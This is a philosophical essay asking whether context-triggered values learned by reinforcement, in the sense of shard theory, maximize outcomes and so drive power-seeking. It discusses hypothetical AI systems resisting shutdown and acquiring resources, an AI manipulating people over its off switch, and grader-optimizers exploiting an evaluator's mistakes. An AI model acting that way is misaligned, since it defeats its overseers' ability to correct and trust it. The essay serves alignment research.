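# Do context-triggered values learned by reinforcement promote outcomes and lead to power-seeking?

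## What shard theory says and why maximizing matters

Shard theory is an account of how values form in people and machines that learn from reward. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, mainly to explain human values, and hoped the explanation would also apply to artificial neural networks. On their view, a person has many learned influences on decisions, each active only in some situations, rather than a single standard for ranking all possible futures. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, uses friendship as its example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to that moment, such as the decision to tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar situations later.

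If an AI system's values are habits of caring that certain situations switch on, does it try to get as much as it can of anything? The best-known arguments that capable AI systems will seek power start from systems that do. An AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible has a use for every factory on Earth, but it is much less obvious what an AI would do with the factories if it cared about paperclips only when somebody asked for one.

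### What reward does to a learner

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts, a numerical score (the reward) comes back, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it will more often do the kind of thing that preceded high scores. In a neural network the adjustment falls on the weights, the numbers that fix how the network turns inputs into outputs. One of the simplest algorithms, REINFORCE, changes the weights $\theta$ after an action $a$ in a situation $s$ by

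$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to the action, the gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so a large $R$ pushes the weights a long way towards repeating the action, and a negative $R$ pushes them away from it. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent $R$, let alone pursue it.

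Turner concluded from this that reward is not the optimization target. He imagines a robot whose trainers press a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot used to do this, such as those for locating the rubbish and grabbing it. The robot may later learn that the button changes its own wiring, but it won't necessarily press the button, because thoughts about the button played no part in earning the earlier rewards. Pope made the same point on the podcast AXRP (2023), calling reward "the chisel that shapes those values".

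Training selects for systems that collect a lot of reward, but Turner doesn't think it follows that those systems will care about reward. The same argument would predict that evolution, which selected for genetic fitness, produced creatures that aim at genetic fitness, and it did not. Also, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward.

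Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who summarised and criticised shard theory in December 2022, is less sure. He argues that as training covers more kinds of task, fewer features of the world correlate with reward in all of them, so a system that pursues reward directly does better than one that pursues an imperfect stand-in. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports a blunter objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's analysis concerned the class of algorithms that includes REINFORCE, and he grants that an idealised planner that explicitly searches for reward would pursue it. In 2022 he assumed that a system early in training would have no concept of reward, but he has since conceded that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning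 begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

After these concessions, Turner's argument still refutes the claim that reward becomes a trained system's goal by definition. Whether a particular system adopts it as a goal depends on the training. Even where Turner is right, a system might maximize something other than reward, as a robot with no interest in its reward could still try to put away as much rubbish as possible.

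### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who learns to drink juice. They assume that the brain starts with some hard-wired reward circuitry, which responds to the taste of sugar among other things, and that the cortex learns nearly everything else from scratch. When the baby gets hold of some juice and tastes it, the sugar triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the computations that were active just before, something like "pouch in front of me, so reach for it". The next time a similar pouch appears, the baby is a little more likely to reach for it.

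After a few rounds of this, the baby has a juice-shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions, formed by similar past reinforcement events. A reinforcement event is a moment in learning when reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward. Shards are context-triggered, meaning they become active only when the agent perceives or thinks about certain features of a situation. The agent's own thoughts can also be the context. Pope mentions shards that activate when a person is thinking rudely and push the next thought towards politeness, with nothing visible from outside.

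Meanwhile the baby is learning a world model, a representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions. It learns this largely by predicting its own sensations. Shard theorists expect most shards to become tied to concepts in the world model. The juice-shard, for example, comes to concern juice as the baby conceives of it, more than a sweet sensation on the tongue. The baby also has a planner, crude at first, which proposes and compares courses of action. An active shard bids on these plans, which means it supports some and opposes others. The juice-shard bids for plans that end in juice, according to the world model, and perhaps against plans that don't.

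At this stage, the shard does whatever has made juice-drinking plans more likely in the past, so the word "bid" is misleading if it suggests a bargainer with a strategy. If bringing up a memory of juice has tended to lead the planner to choose drinking, reinforcement will have strengthened the habit of bringing it up at such moments. The shard is no more likely to produce a trick the baby has never tried than any random act, however well the trick would work. It does not search for the best way to get juice, and it does nothing when there is no juice in the room and the baby isn't thinking of any. On Pope and Turner's account, some shards later come to plan ahead.

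### One utility function, several, or none

Decision theorists usually describe a rational agent by a single utility function, which assigns a number $U(o)$ to every outcome $o$. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$. Utility is the agent's maximand, the quantity it acts to maximize, and the utility function is the same in every context.

Other theorists model the agent as a set of subagents whose bargaining or competition produces its behaviour. Each subagent maximizes its own utility function, although the agent as a whole may behave inconsistently.

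Shard theorists drop that last requirement. A shard need not be an agent. It might not plan, or have a goal that it pursues from one situation to the next. Pope compares shards to "little classifiers", or to entries in a lookup table. A baby with a juice-shard and a shard for playing with adults may turn from the bottle to an interesting uncle and back again, and this behaviour need not maximize any quantity in the baby or in any part of the baby. The border with the subagent view is blurry, because some versions of that view also allow for parts that are inactive most of the time or that only carry out habits.

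Pope argues against the single utility function partly by observing that some people keep Oreos out of sight because they want to stay fit. A person with one fixed utility for eating Oreos and another for fitness would weigh one against the other, and hiding the Oreos would be pointless. Hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a shard that was inactive a moment earlier, because the shards active during calm reflection can then keep that shard from influencing the decision. This is evidence against a single fixed function, but it does little to distinguish shards from subagents, since a subagent devoted to fitness would also hide the Oreos.

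Any behaviour maximizes something, and Pope thinks this makes the idea of a utility function empty. A brick, for example, maximizes its compliance with the laws of physics. Machine learning researchers sometimes rewrite a neural network as a procedure that minimizes an "energy function", with exactly the same outputs, but the energy function is no more informative about the network's goals than the raw weights are. A narrower and more useful question is whether the agent's actions, across situations, tend to maximize some quantity in its world model, such as litres of juice, number of paperclips, or a complicated mixture of many things.

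Pope doubts that the brain's learned evaluations supply one. He compares them to a classifier trained on 200 examples of positive and negative sentiment and attached to a language model. The classifier can steer the model towards cheerful text, but the sentence with the highest possible score would probably be nonsense. He thinks people's learned evaluations also nudge thought in familiar circumstances, and that people do not try to maximize the scores themselves. For example, hardly anyone wants brain surgery that would leave them unshakeably convinced that all is well.

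### A programme without a formal definition

David Udell's *Shard Theory* describes shard theory as a research programme that aims to explain how the reinforcement schedules of learning agents relate to the values they end up with. Its proponents have no agreed formal definition of a shard. Chan found neither a precise definition nor a procedure for picking out shards from a description of an agent. He also found no specific claims about what form bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard carries or how the bids combine into an action. He was not sure how he would identify a shard in a neural network, or even in himself, and he was not convinced that shards are the right level at which to describe an agent. He asked for a formalism, even a toy one, and for experiments on small networks.

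Half a year later, Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Pope whether a given shard can both suggest and judge plans. Pope declined to say because he had no evidence for one arrangement over another. That is a fair answer, but it leaves a good deal unspecified.

How much this matters for maximizing is easy to see with a made-up rule. Suppose that the planner adds up the bids. Let $b_i(p)$ be the support that shard $i$ gives to plan $p$ when fully active, and $a_i(c)$ the degree to which context $c$ activates it. The planner then picks the plan with the highest value of

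$$V_c(p) = \sum_i a_i(c)\, b_i(p)$$

If the activations never changed, $V$ would be one fixed standard for every situation. If each bid also depended only on the expected value of some function of outcomes, the agent would be an ordinary utility maximizer whose utility function has several parts. When the activations change with the context, the standard changes too, and the agent may later undo what it did earlier. Shard theorists have not settled on this rule or any other, so anyone who argues that agents made of shards do or don't maximize has to assume one.

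### From goals to power

The worry about maximizers goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later condensed the argument using the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot should try to stay on, because it plays no chess when it is off. Similar reasoning gives it a motive to acquire resources, which it can use to play better, and to prevent changes to its goal, since it would play less chess if it had a different one. Nick Bostrom generalised this point as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, among them survival and resources, because those means raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He also holds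 that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together these claims suggest that a sufficiently capable system would seek power, meaning control over what happens in the world, almost regardless of what it cares about.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin presents Bostrom's argument as two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals. The second is that acquiring such resources would promote a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are. Together, the premises imply that almost any superintelligent agent has such a reason. Sharadin accepts the first premise but disputes the second, arguing that existing philosophical accounts of promotion do not support it.

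Shard theory gives a reason to doubt an assumption behind both premises, that the agent has goals to promote and so acts to raise the probability or amount of an outcome by whatever means do so best. An agent might instead honour a value by respecting it in its own conduct, or have a value that does not reach beyond the situations that activate it. For example, a chess robot might have a shard that is active only in front of a board, where it supports strong moves. If an engineer reaches for the off switch while the robot is in a room with no board, the shard is inactive and nothing in the robot favours resisting her. Omohundro's reasoning does not apply to this robot unless future chess games give it a reason to act now.

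Omohundro also argued that systems able to improve themselves will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. If that is right, a loose collection of shards may eventually become a maximizer.

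## What it takes for a value to promote an outcome

Someone who cares about non-violence can try to minimise violence in the world, or she can refuse to be violent herself. These usually lead to the same conduct, but not when one violent act would prevent several others. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls the first response promoting a value and the second honouring it. He uses the distinction to sort theories about what people ought to do, but it can also describe what an agent is disposed to do. The usual arguments about power-seeking concern agents that promote their values.

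### Two kinds of pacifist

In *Consequentialism* (1991), Pettit wrote of honouring a value. In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000), he writes of instantiating a pattern in one's own behaviour, and says in a footnote that he means the same thing. His example is a pair of pacifists for whom non-violence is the only value. One thinks that people should be non-violent even if this leads to more violence in the world. The other thinks that people should do whatever leads to the least violence overall, and would fight a war to end all wars. Pettit notes that the Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second. Their stance on the first war alone would not have shown which kind of pacifist each of them was.

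Promoting a value and honouring it require different actions only in perverse circumstances, but Pettit thinks these are common enough, because one person's actions change other people's incentives and opportunities. The best way to get people to renounce violence may be to use it to threaten anyone who won't renounce it. A parent may do more for the world's children by urging other parents to help theirs than by looking after her own. Someone who promotes the value takes such opportunities, while someone who honours it doesn't, though she may be just as sorry about the violence or the neglected children elsewhere.

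*Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit, 2024) describes promotion as choosing the option that maximizes the amount of value one can rationally expect. An agent can do this without calculating every time. If people who keep their promises without thinking do more good than people who weigh up each promise, an agent that promotes the good will keep promises without thinking. So a habit doesn't prove that an agent merely honours a value. It matters more whether the agent would drop the habit once it stopped producing the valued thing. Pettit says that an agent pursuing a goal "controls for" it, meaning that the agent would still succeed if the situation changed in a range of ways.

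### One friend or five

Suppose that five newcomers will befriend a woman if she tells them a secret that an old friend told her. If she does, the old friend will find out and never speak to her again. If she values friendship and promotes it by maximizing the number of her friendships, she should tell them, because she would lose one friend and gain five.

T. M. Scanlon thinks that telling would be a poor way to show how much she values friendship. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he grants that someone who values friendship has reason to keep up her friendships, look for new ones and perhaps encourage friendship among other people. But he thinks she has reason above all to be a good friend, for example by being loyal and spending time with her friends, and that these reasons take priority when the two kinds conflict. Scanlon accepts that the only reasons pleasure and pain give us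 may be reasons to promote pleasure and prevent pain. He thinks other values also give us other kinds of reasons, and gives scientific knowledge as a second example.

Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, replies that a promoter can keep the secret too. His reply depends on three claims. Friendship consists largely of caring about good things in a friend's life, such as her happiness. These things count for more, from one's own point of view, when one shares a history with her. Caring about a good is always worth less than the good itself, perhaps a quarter as much.

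Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the betrayal would deprive the old friend of happiness worth 100 from the woman's point of view. Each new friendship would consist in caring about a similar amount of happiness. Without a shared history, this happiness counts for only 60, and caring about it is worth a quarter of that, or 15. Five new friendships are then worth 75, so the woman keeps the secret. Hurka admits that the priority isn't absolute, and with these numbers the woman would tell for the sake of seven new friendships, which are worth 105.

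He can block this too, because he allows for constraints, which forbid some acts even when those acts would have the best consequences. A promoter of friendship could accept a constraint against lying to or cheating a friend. However, a constraint is not something one promotes, so the woman's loyalty would then play the role Scanlon said it did, whatever the theory calls it. Hurka says the view that all value calls for promotion may well be false. He claims only that one can't refute it by appealing to friendship.

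Hurka's argument implies that a single refusal to betray a friend doesn't show whether the woman is promoting friendship, because she could be promoting a suitably weighted quantity of it. A better test is to raise the offer to fifty friends, or five hundred. If she refuses no matter how many she is offered, either the weights are enormous or she isn't promoting friendship at all.

### More likely than what?

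To promote an outcome is to make it more probable, or to raise the expected amount of it. If $X$ is the amount of the outcome, an action $a$ promotes it relative to an alternative $b$ when

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid a] > \mathbb{E}[X \mid b]$$

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, $X$ is 1 or 0 and its expected amount is its probability. The definition also needs a baseline, which is the alternative $b$. Suppose two friends have quarrelled and a third wants them to make up. Their chance of doing so is 30% if she leaves them alone, 50% if she phones them and 80% if she invites them to dinner. Phoning promotes a reconciliation relative to leaving them alone but sets it back relative to inviting them to dinner.

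Philosophers disagree about what an outcome's probability, given an action, must exceed for the action to promote it. DiPaolo and Behrends (2015) call this the Baseline Question in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*. D. Justin Coates proposed using the outcome's intrinsic probability. He says a fair die has an intrinsic probability of 1/6 of landing on 3, even if God would make it land on 3 every time. Taken literally, this proposal has the odd result that whistling before such a throw promotes a 3, and so does keeping quiet, because the probability of a 3 is 1 in both cases.

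Sharadin suggested that an action can also promote a desire by making the world fit it better. Someone who has three bars of chocolate and wants six promotes her desire by getting a fourth, even if this doesn't make her more likely to get six. DiPaolo and Behrends answer that a person who wants six bars probably also wants more than she has, and that the fourth bar satisfies this second desire. If she cared only about having six, it isn't obvious that a fourth would promote her desire.

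Their dispute is about when somebody has a reason to act, and Sharadin's criticism of Bostrom depends on it. Whether an agent maximizes is a simpler question, because we only need to compare each option with the best of the others, much as Pettit does. In this sense, an agent promotes an outcome if it tends to choose whichever option it expects to produce the most of that outcome. To promote a reconciliation between her quarrelling friends, the woman therefore has to give the dinner. If she only phones, she helps, but something else is guiding her choice, such as the cost of the food.

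We also need to specify whether the outcome comes in amounts. Suppose the choice is between a 50% chance of ten litres of juice and a 90% chance of one litre. The expected amounts are 5 litres and 0.9 litres. An agent that wants as much juice as possible will choose the first option, while an agent that just wants to have some juice will choose the second. These agents are promoting different outcomes.

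### Every policy maximizes something

Like Pope's brick, every agent maximizes something. Let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every situation $s$, and define a utility function over situations and actions by

$$u(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum. This construction works for any agent, even a thermostat. But nobody can write the function down without already knowing the policy, so we can't use it to predict what the agent will do in a situation that nobody has looked at.

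A similar problem arises in ethics. According to *Reasons for Action*, an encyclopedia entry on reasons that apply only to particular agents, Thomas Nagel held that performing an action is a trivial way of promoting it. For example, a woman who calls her friend promotes calling her friend. In that sense, someone who keeps a secret promotes secret-keeping, and honouring a value is also a way of promoting something.

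Utility has to depend on less than this before the claim that an agent maximizes it can be false. One natural restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world and not on what the agent did to get there. Take a world with two states, A and B. At each step the agent can stay where it is or switch, and it receives the utility of the state in which it ends up. Later steps count for a little less than earlier ones, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Starting from A, an agent that always switches collects $u(B)$, then $\gamma u(A)$, then $\gamma^2 u(B)$, and so on, while an agent that always stays collects $u(A)$ every time. Adding these up, switching is at least as good as staying only if

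$$\frac{u(B) + \gamma u(A)}{1-\gamma^2} \;\ge\; \frac{u(A)}{1-\gamma}$$

This simplifies to $u(B) \ge u(A)$. The same calculation starting from B gives $u(A) \ge u(B)$. "Always switch" is therefore optimal only if both states are worth the same, in which case every other policy is optimal too. If one state were better, an agent that always switches would keep leaving it.

The agent can either stay or switch in each of the two states, so it has four fixed policies. Two of them, "get to A and stay there" and "get to B and stay there", fit an agent that prefers one state to the other. The other two, "always switch" and "always stay", fit only an agent with no preference between the states. So the claim that an agent in this world has a preference between the states and acts optimally on it rules out two of the four policies.

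But the restriction rules out less behaviour the more the state records. If the state includes a counter of how many times the agent has switched, an agent that prefers higher counts will always switch, even though its utility function depends only on states. If the state records everything the agent has ever done, any behaviour is again optimal for some utility function. So the claim that an agent maximizes something has content only if the speaker could have named the quantity, such as litres of juice, before seeing all of the agent's choices.

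### Preferences about how things end up

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws a similar distinction in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), based on when the things an agent cares about take place. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing how the world would be after they are finished, and typically long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens while the agent is acting. Byrnes later added in the comments that an agent that cares about the state of the universe in both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still has preferences purely over future states, because the period in which it is acting plays no great role.

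Byrnes illustrates this with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap the pineapple for mushroom, another to swap the mushroom back for pineapple, and keeps going. The customer is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he ends up with. But Byrnes points out that he may not care about pizza at all. He may enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, and be paying for that. Byrnes also reports Rohin Shah's general result that an agent with preferences over entire histories of the universe can show any outward behaviour while satisfying its preferences perfectly.

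Byrnes raised this because researchers had struggled to find a utility function over future states that makes an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people turn it off or change its goals, without resisting and without trying to bring the shutdown about itself. He suspects that a utility function over future states was the wrong thing to look for. An AI that wants humans to end up in control could take power from them now and hand it back much later, which it could not do if it wanted them to remain in control. He sketched an AI that scores each plan on how many paperclips there will ultimately be and on whether humans remain in control, then combines the scores. He concedes that an AI that cared only about future paperclips would make more of them. One critic complains in the comments that the proposal is too vague to assess without any mathematics. Byrnes has grown somewhat more sceptical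 of this line of research, though he still thinks that nobody has shown it to be hopeless.

Byrnes's distinction differs from Pettit's. The rude customer cares only about what happens during the meal, but he might still promote it single-mindedly, for example by saving up for a year of pizza swaps or bribing the manager to move the kitchen further away. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives an example closer to the original problem, in which an AI promotes what it prefers even though the preference is about events along the way. Suppose the AI prefers histories in which it turns off whenever someone presses the switch to histories in which someone presses it and nothing happens. If it also ranks histories in which nobody presses the switch higher or lower than the others, it has an incentive to manipulate people into not pressing or pressing it, even though its preference sounds corrigible.

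To tell whether an agent promotes what it values, we therefore need to know both what it values and how its choices change with its circumstances.

### Four tests of promotion

The friendship case and the definitions above suggest four things to try.

1. *The value responds to amounts.* If a plan would bring about more of the valued thing, the agent supports it more strongly, and this sometimes changes what it does. The woman with the secret passes if she would tell for fifty new friends though not for five.
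2. *Any effective means will do.* When the agent learns of a better way of getting the valued thing, it switches to it, even if the new way looks nothing like the old one. A promoter of reconciliation who has always phoned will give a dinner once she knows that dinners work better.
3. *The agent accepts a violation now for more later.* Pettit's second pacifist, who would fight the war to end all wars, passes this test and his first fails it.
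4. *The agent works to create occasions for the value.* Someone who maximizes the number of promises she keeps will go round making small promises that are easy to keep. Most people who value promise-keeping would find this bizarre.

An agent that only honours a value fails the third test, because honouring a value means declining such trades. It also fails the second, because it rules out some means however well they work, and it usually fails the fourth. It passes the first test in some cases but not others. A loyal friend with one free evening may well spend it with whichever friend needs her more, so she does take amounts into account, but she stops doing so when the larger amount requires a betrayal.

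The result of the fourth test depends on which quantity the agent promotes. A person who minimizes the number of promises she breaks is promoting an outcome just as much as the one who maximizes the number she keeps, but she will make as few promises as she can and may even try to prevent occasions for promising. Before using the test, one has to say which quantity the agent is supposed to be promoting and work out whether more occasions would increase it.

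Some agents are hard to classify. In a footnote to his 2000 paper, Pettit distinguishes the demand that a person follow a pattern over her whole life from the stricter demand that she follow it at every moment. Someone who accepts only the first demand might betray one friend today to avoid betraying five later, but she would not do so to prevent five betrayals by other people. She therefore passes the third test only for her own conduct.

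Pettit's 2024 chapter raises a harder case. He argues that someone who honours respect is in effect promoting a good of her own, her delivery of respect. This may be a fair way to classify moral theories, but it describes most people who honour respect poorly. A person who maximized her own delivery of respect would arrange to meet as many people as possible to show them respect. One could avoid this result by saying that she promotes respect towards whomever she is dealing with at the moment. But that quantity is so specific to one agent and one moment that it hardly differs from a utility function that assigns 1 to each action she takes.

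Values with a ceiling are another borderline case. A thirsty person wants enough water and is indifferent to having more, so above that amount she fails the first test. Pettit thinks it irrational to settle for a satisfactory amount of a good when getting more is just as easy, but that holds only if more would be better by the agent's own standards, and for the thirsty person it wouldn't be. Below the ceiling she can pass all four tests. She may also keep trying to raise the probability that she will have enough, and there is no obvious point at which she would stop.

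An agent with several values can seem not to promote an outcome even when one of its values does. Suppose that a woman promotes friendship and honours honesty. If she turns down a lie that would win her fifty friends, an observer might conclude that she doesn't promote friendship, when her honesty outweighed it. A fairer test would let her win the fifty friends honestly, by a method she has never tried. Similarly, when an agent made of shards refuses a plan, the refusal may show only that another shard was active and bid against it.

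## Whether a context-triggered value can still promote

Calling a value context-triggered describes when it influences decisions, not what it favours while it is active. A stamp collector may forget about stamps for months, then go to an auction and spend her rent on as many as she can get. Her value has a narrow trigger, meaning the features of a situation that activate it. But its object, meaning what it judges options by, is the number of stamps she will own, and at the auction she promotes that as single-mindedly as a maximizer would.

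| | Promotes its object | Does not promote its object |
|---|---|---|
| **Always on** | An AI that always picks the plan it expects to yield the most paperclips | A person who never lies, whatever a lie would achieve |
| **Triggered** | The stamp collector at the auction | A person who reaches for any sweet she sees, even one behind glass |

The usual arguments about power-seeking concern agents in the top left cell. An agent with context-triggered values belongs in the bottom row, but we can't infer its column from that.

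A single shard may belong in both. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (Turner, 2022), Turner pictures a shard for candy as a few thousand small rules. One rule makes a person grab candy when she sees it. Another makes her salivate when she is hungry and hears the word "candy", which doesn't help her get any. A third applies when she is hungry, her sugar level is low and she has a half-formed plan in which candy seems obtainable. It gives her planner the subgoal of obtaining candy. The planner can then use any means it finds, so she promotes having some candy while this rule is active.

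### Five dishes or fifty

The made-up rule for adding up bids, $V_c(p) = \sum_i a_i(c)\, b_i(p)$, separates the trigger, which is in the activation $a_i(c)$, from the object, which is in the bid $b_i(p)$. Shard theory doesn't specify such a rule, so what follows is only an illustration.

Suppose a woman has a tidiness shard that is fully active in her kitchen ($a = 1$) and inactive everywhere else ($a = 0$). In the kitchen, she considers two plans. Plan A is to wash the 5 dishes in the sink. Plan B is to take over the kitchen. She would collect every dirty dish in the building, change the lock so that nobody else can cook, and end up with 50 clean dishes. With the same trigger, her choice depends on what the shard's bids track. If they track the number of clean dishes, A scores 5 and B scores 50, so she takes over the kitchen. If they track how closely a plan resembles the washing-up she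 has done before, A might score 5 and B only 1, so she washes the dishes in the sink.

Weaker activation doesn't change which plan wins. At half strength, the scores are 2.5 and 25 if the bids depend on the number of dishes, and 2.5 and 0.5 if they depend on resemblance. When only one shard is active, the context affects whether it acts but not which plan it ranks first.

How active a shard is matters once there are other shards. Say the woman also has a shard for getting on with her housemates, which is always fully active and bids $-30$ for plan B and 0 for plan A. If her tidiness shard counts clean dishes and is active to degree $a$, plan A scores $5a$ and plan B scores $50a - 30$, so plan B wins only if $a$ is greater than 2/3. She takes over the kitchen when the mess is right in front of her, and drops the idea when she has half forgotten the mess. The other shard restrains her, and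 the context affects only whether its bid is large enough to do so.

A narrow trigger also doesn't necessarily limit a plan's effects. If plan B required a week of negotiations with the landlord, it might lapse as soon as she left the kitchen, but the new lock stays on the door after the shard is no longer active. The object could also have a narrow scope, such as clean dishes in this kitchen tonight, but that would be a fact about $b$. A shard that is active only in the kitchen could just as well favour clean dishes everywhere for the next century.

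*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* is an informal attempt to put numbers on shards, and every shard in it is a triggered promoter. One shard, Fatman, likes doughnuts, and another, Littleboy, likes being thin. Fatman has 10 units of bidding power in a room with a doughnut, 5 next door to one, and 1 in front of a mirror or in an unremarkable room. Littleboy has 10 in front of a mirror and 1 in the other three places. The framework leaves open how these numbers combine. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, Fatman has 15 units if the numbers add and 50 if they multiply, and perhaps a second doughnut should count for less than the first.

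In this model, each shard always spends its bids on the actions it expects to achieve its end. A reader asked whether this is what stops people from explaining any behaviour by saying that a shard bid for it, and whether shards were supposed to be reasonably farsighted, like standard expected utility maximizers. The answer was "Basically, yes." This makes the model easier to test, but it assumes that shards promote outcomes instead of showing that they do. A baby's reflex of reaching for a juice pouch is a shard on Pope and Turner's account, but it would not count as one in this model.

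### What Turner's definition commits him to

By Turner's definition, a person values doing well at school if something influences their decisions in a range of contexts and "upweights actions and plans that lead to" results such as learning and good grades. He defines the value by its results, so it already looks more like promoting than honouring. Someone who honours learning might refuse to cheat even when cheating would free up time to learn more, and the definition includes no such refusal.

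But the definition requires less than promotion does. It doesn't require the influence to grow with the amount of learning, or to carry over to a new and better method. The phrase "plans that lead to" candy is also ambiguous. A habit of grabbing candy on sight could fit it, since grabbing usually leads to candy. Yet someone with that habit would still grab if the candy were behind glass. A promoter would stop, because her support for a plan depends on where she expects it to lead.

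Turner's discussion of what it takes to keep a value fits either reading. He thinks a person would probably still value candy if you deleted many of the small rules in her candy shard or changed their strengths. For example, you could make her respond to the word "sweets" instead of "candy", or lower the level of hunger at which a rule applies. Replacing the concept of candy with that of flowers would matter more, since she would then eat flowers when hungry. It would also matter how many situations activate the shard, how strongly, and how often she is in them. He calls such influences nonrobust, meaning that they needn't be right in every conceivable situation for her life to contain a lot of candy.

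He then says that talk of maximizing a value is, taken literally, a type error. A value is a circuit in the network that makes the decisions. It takes in a mental context and changes what the agent is likely to do or think next. The circuit need not rank its outputs, let alone score them, so there may be nothing to maximize. The opposing view, which Aronowitz (2024) describes as the straightforward answer in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, is that people decide using explicit value representations in the mind, and that these representations are their values. Work on reinforcement learning suggests a more specific version, with one representation for the expected value of actions and another for the intrinsic reward of outcomes. If this view were a complete account, a person's head would contain numbers that a planner could try to increase. Turner is fairly confident that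 his own head contains nothing that one could increase without limit and still get a future with candy in it.

Turner may be right that maximizing a shard is a type error, but an agent can still try to get as many kilograms of candy as possible, even if no part of it computes a "candy-value" score. He concedes in a footnote that many people who speak of maximizing their values mean something of this sort, such as doing as well as they can by what they care about.

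In his description, an AI that values diamonds clearly promotes them, since it "chooses plans based on how many diamonds they lead to". He also sketches a program for this AI, which starts with the plan of doing nothing and uses a generative model to propose five changes. The program predicts the consequences of each change and adopts one if the diamond shard rates the result higher than the current plan. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement, then acts. The agent in this sketch responds to amounts and adopts better means when it finds them, so it passes at least two of the four tests of promotion.

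### Caring about hard work and caring about the rating

Turner does think that such an agent differs from a particular kind of maximizer. He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or she could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. Turner calls the first son value-child and the second evaluation-child.

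Evaluation-child looks for the plan that his mother would rate highest. As he gets cleverer, he can find plans that exploit mistakes in her judgement. For example, if she has a crush on the gym teacher, she may overrate plans in which her son spends time near the teacher. To keep evaluation-child working hard, she would have to judge every plan he could think of without such mistakes. Turner calls such agents grader-optimizers, and thinks it is hopeless to try to make their graders good enough.

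The statistical part of the problem is called the optimizer's curse. Someone who rates several options with some error and picks the highest-rated one tends to pick one she has overrated. Suppose that all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. The chosen option is then overrated by about 0.85 points on average if there are 3 options, 3.2 if there are 1,000 and 4.9 if there are a million. This kind of error grows slowly with the number of options. The main danger to evaluation-child's mother is that her judgement fails completely on a few of all the possible plans, and a wide enough search will find them.

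Value-child also rates plans and can make mistakes. But he wants to work hard, and a plan that only tricks him into expecting hard work won't achieve that. If he can foresee the trick, he has a reason to avoid it. Turner makes the same argument about the AI that values diamonds. It could search for plans in which it simulates a hostile superintelligence that talks it into something, or it could look for better ways to synthesise diamonds. It predicts that the first search would yield few diamonds, so it spends its time on synthesis. Turner writes that values steer optimization and "are not optimized against". He accepts that somebody might feed such an agent a misleading plan, or that it might stumble on one. He claims only that the diamond shard won't bid for a plan in which the shard gets fooled.

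Rohin Shah was not persuaded that the diamond program differs sharply from a grader-optimizer. In the comments on Turner's essay, he called it an ordinary consequentialist and asked why it didn't count as a grader-optimizer too, since it keeps changing the plan to raise the diamond shard's rating. Turner replied that a series of local improvements need not find the highest-rated of all plans, just as training a neural network by small steps doesn't reliably find the best possible weights. He added that an agent rewarded for getting high marks from a diamond-grader will have learned tricks for dealing with graders and will tend to think of plans like "study how the grader works", while an agent rewarded for collecting diamonds will mostly have ideas about diamonds.

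Shah accepted most of this but couldn't see how it changed the conclusion. In both designs, some predictive model has to detect when a plan involves a deception, and a grader that evaluates the plan carefully might detect it too. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition of a grader-optimizer.

Steven Byrnes raised a different difficulty, which is that what counts as an exploit depends on whose standards one uses. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, and the AI ends up valuing diamonds as the AI understands them. If the two concepts differ, the AI may find what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds but the programmer considers a loophole. The AI isn't fooling itself, so its wish not to be fooled won't help the programmer. After further discussion, Turner attributed much of their disagreement to his own unclear writing.

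The contrast between the two children holds despite these objections, but it is a difference in what each design promotes, which is high ratings for evaluation-child and diamonds for the AI that values diamonds. If Turner is right, the second design is much less likely to end in self-deception, but that is no reason to think it pursues diamonds any less.

### Extreme plans that work

A strong planner might still find extreme plans that the active shards favour, and Turner's argument about self-deception would rule out only those that rest on a mistake. Plan B doesn't rest on one, because it would produce 50 clean dishes. A woman whose shard counts clean dishes could think about the plan indefinitely without finding an error.

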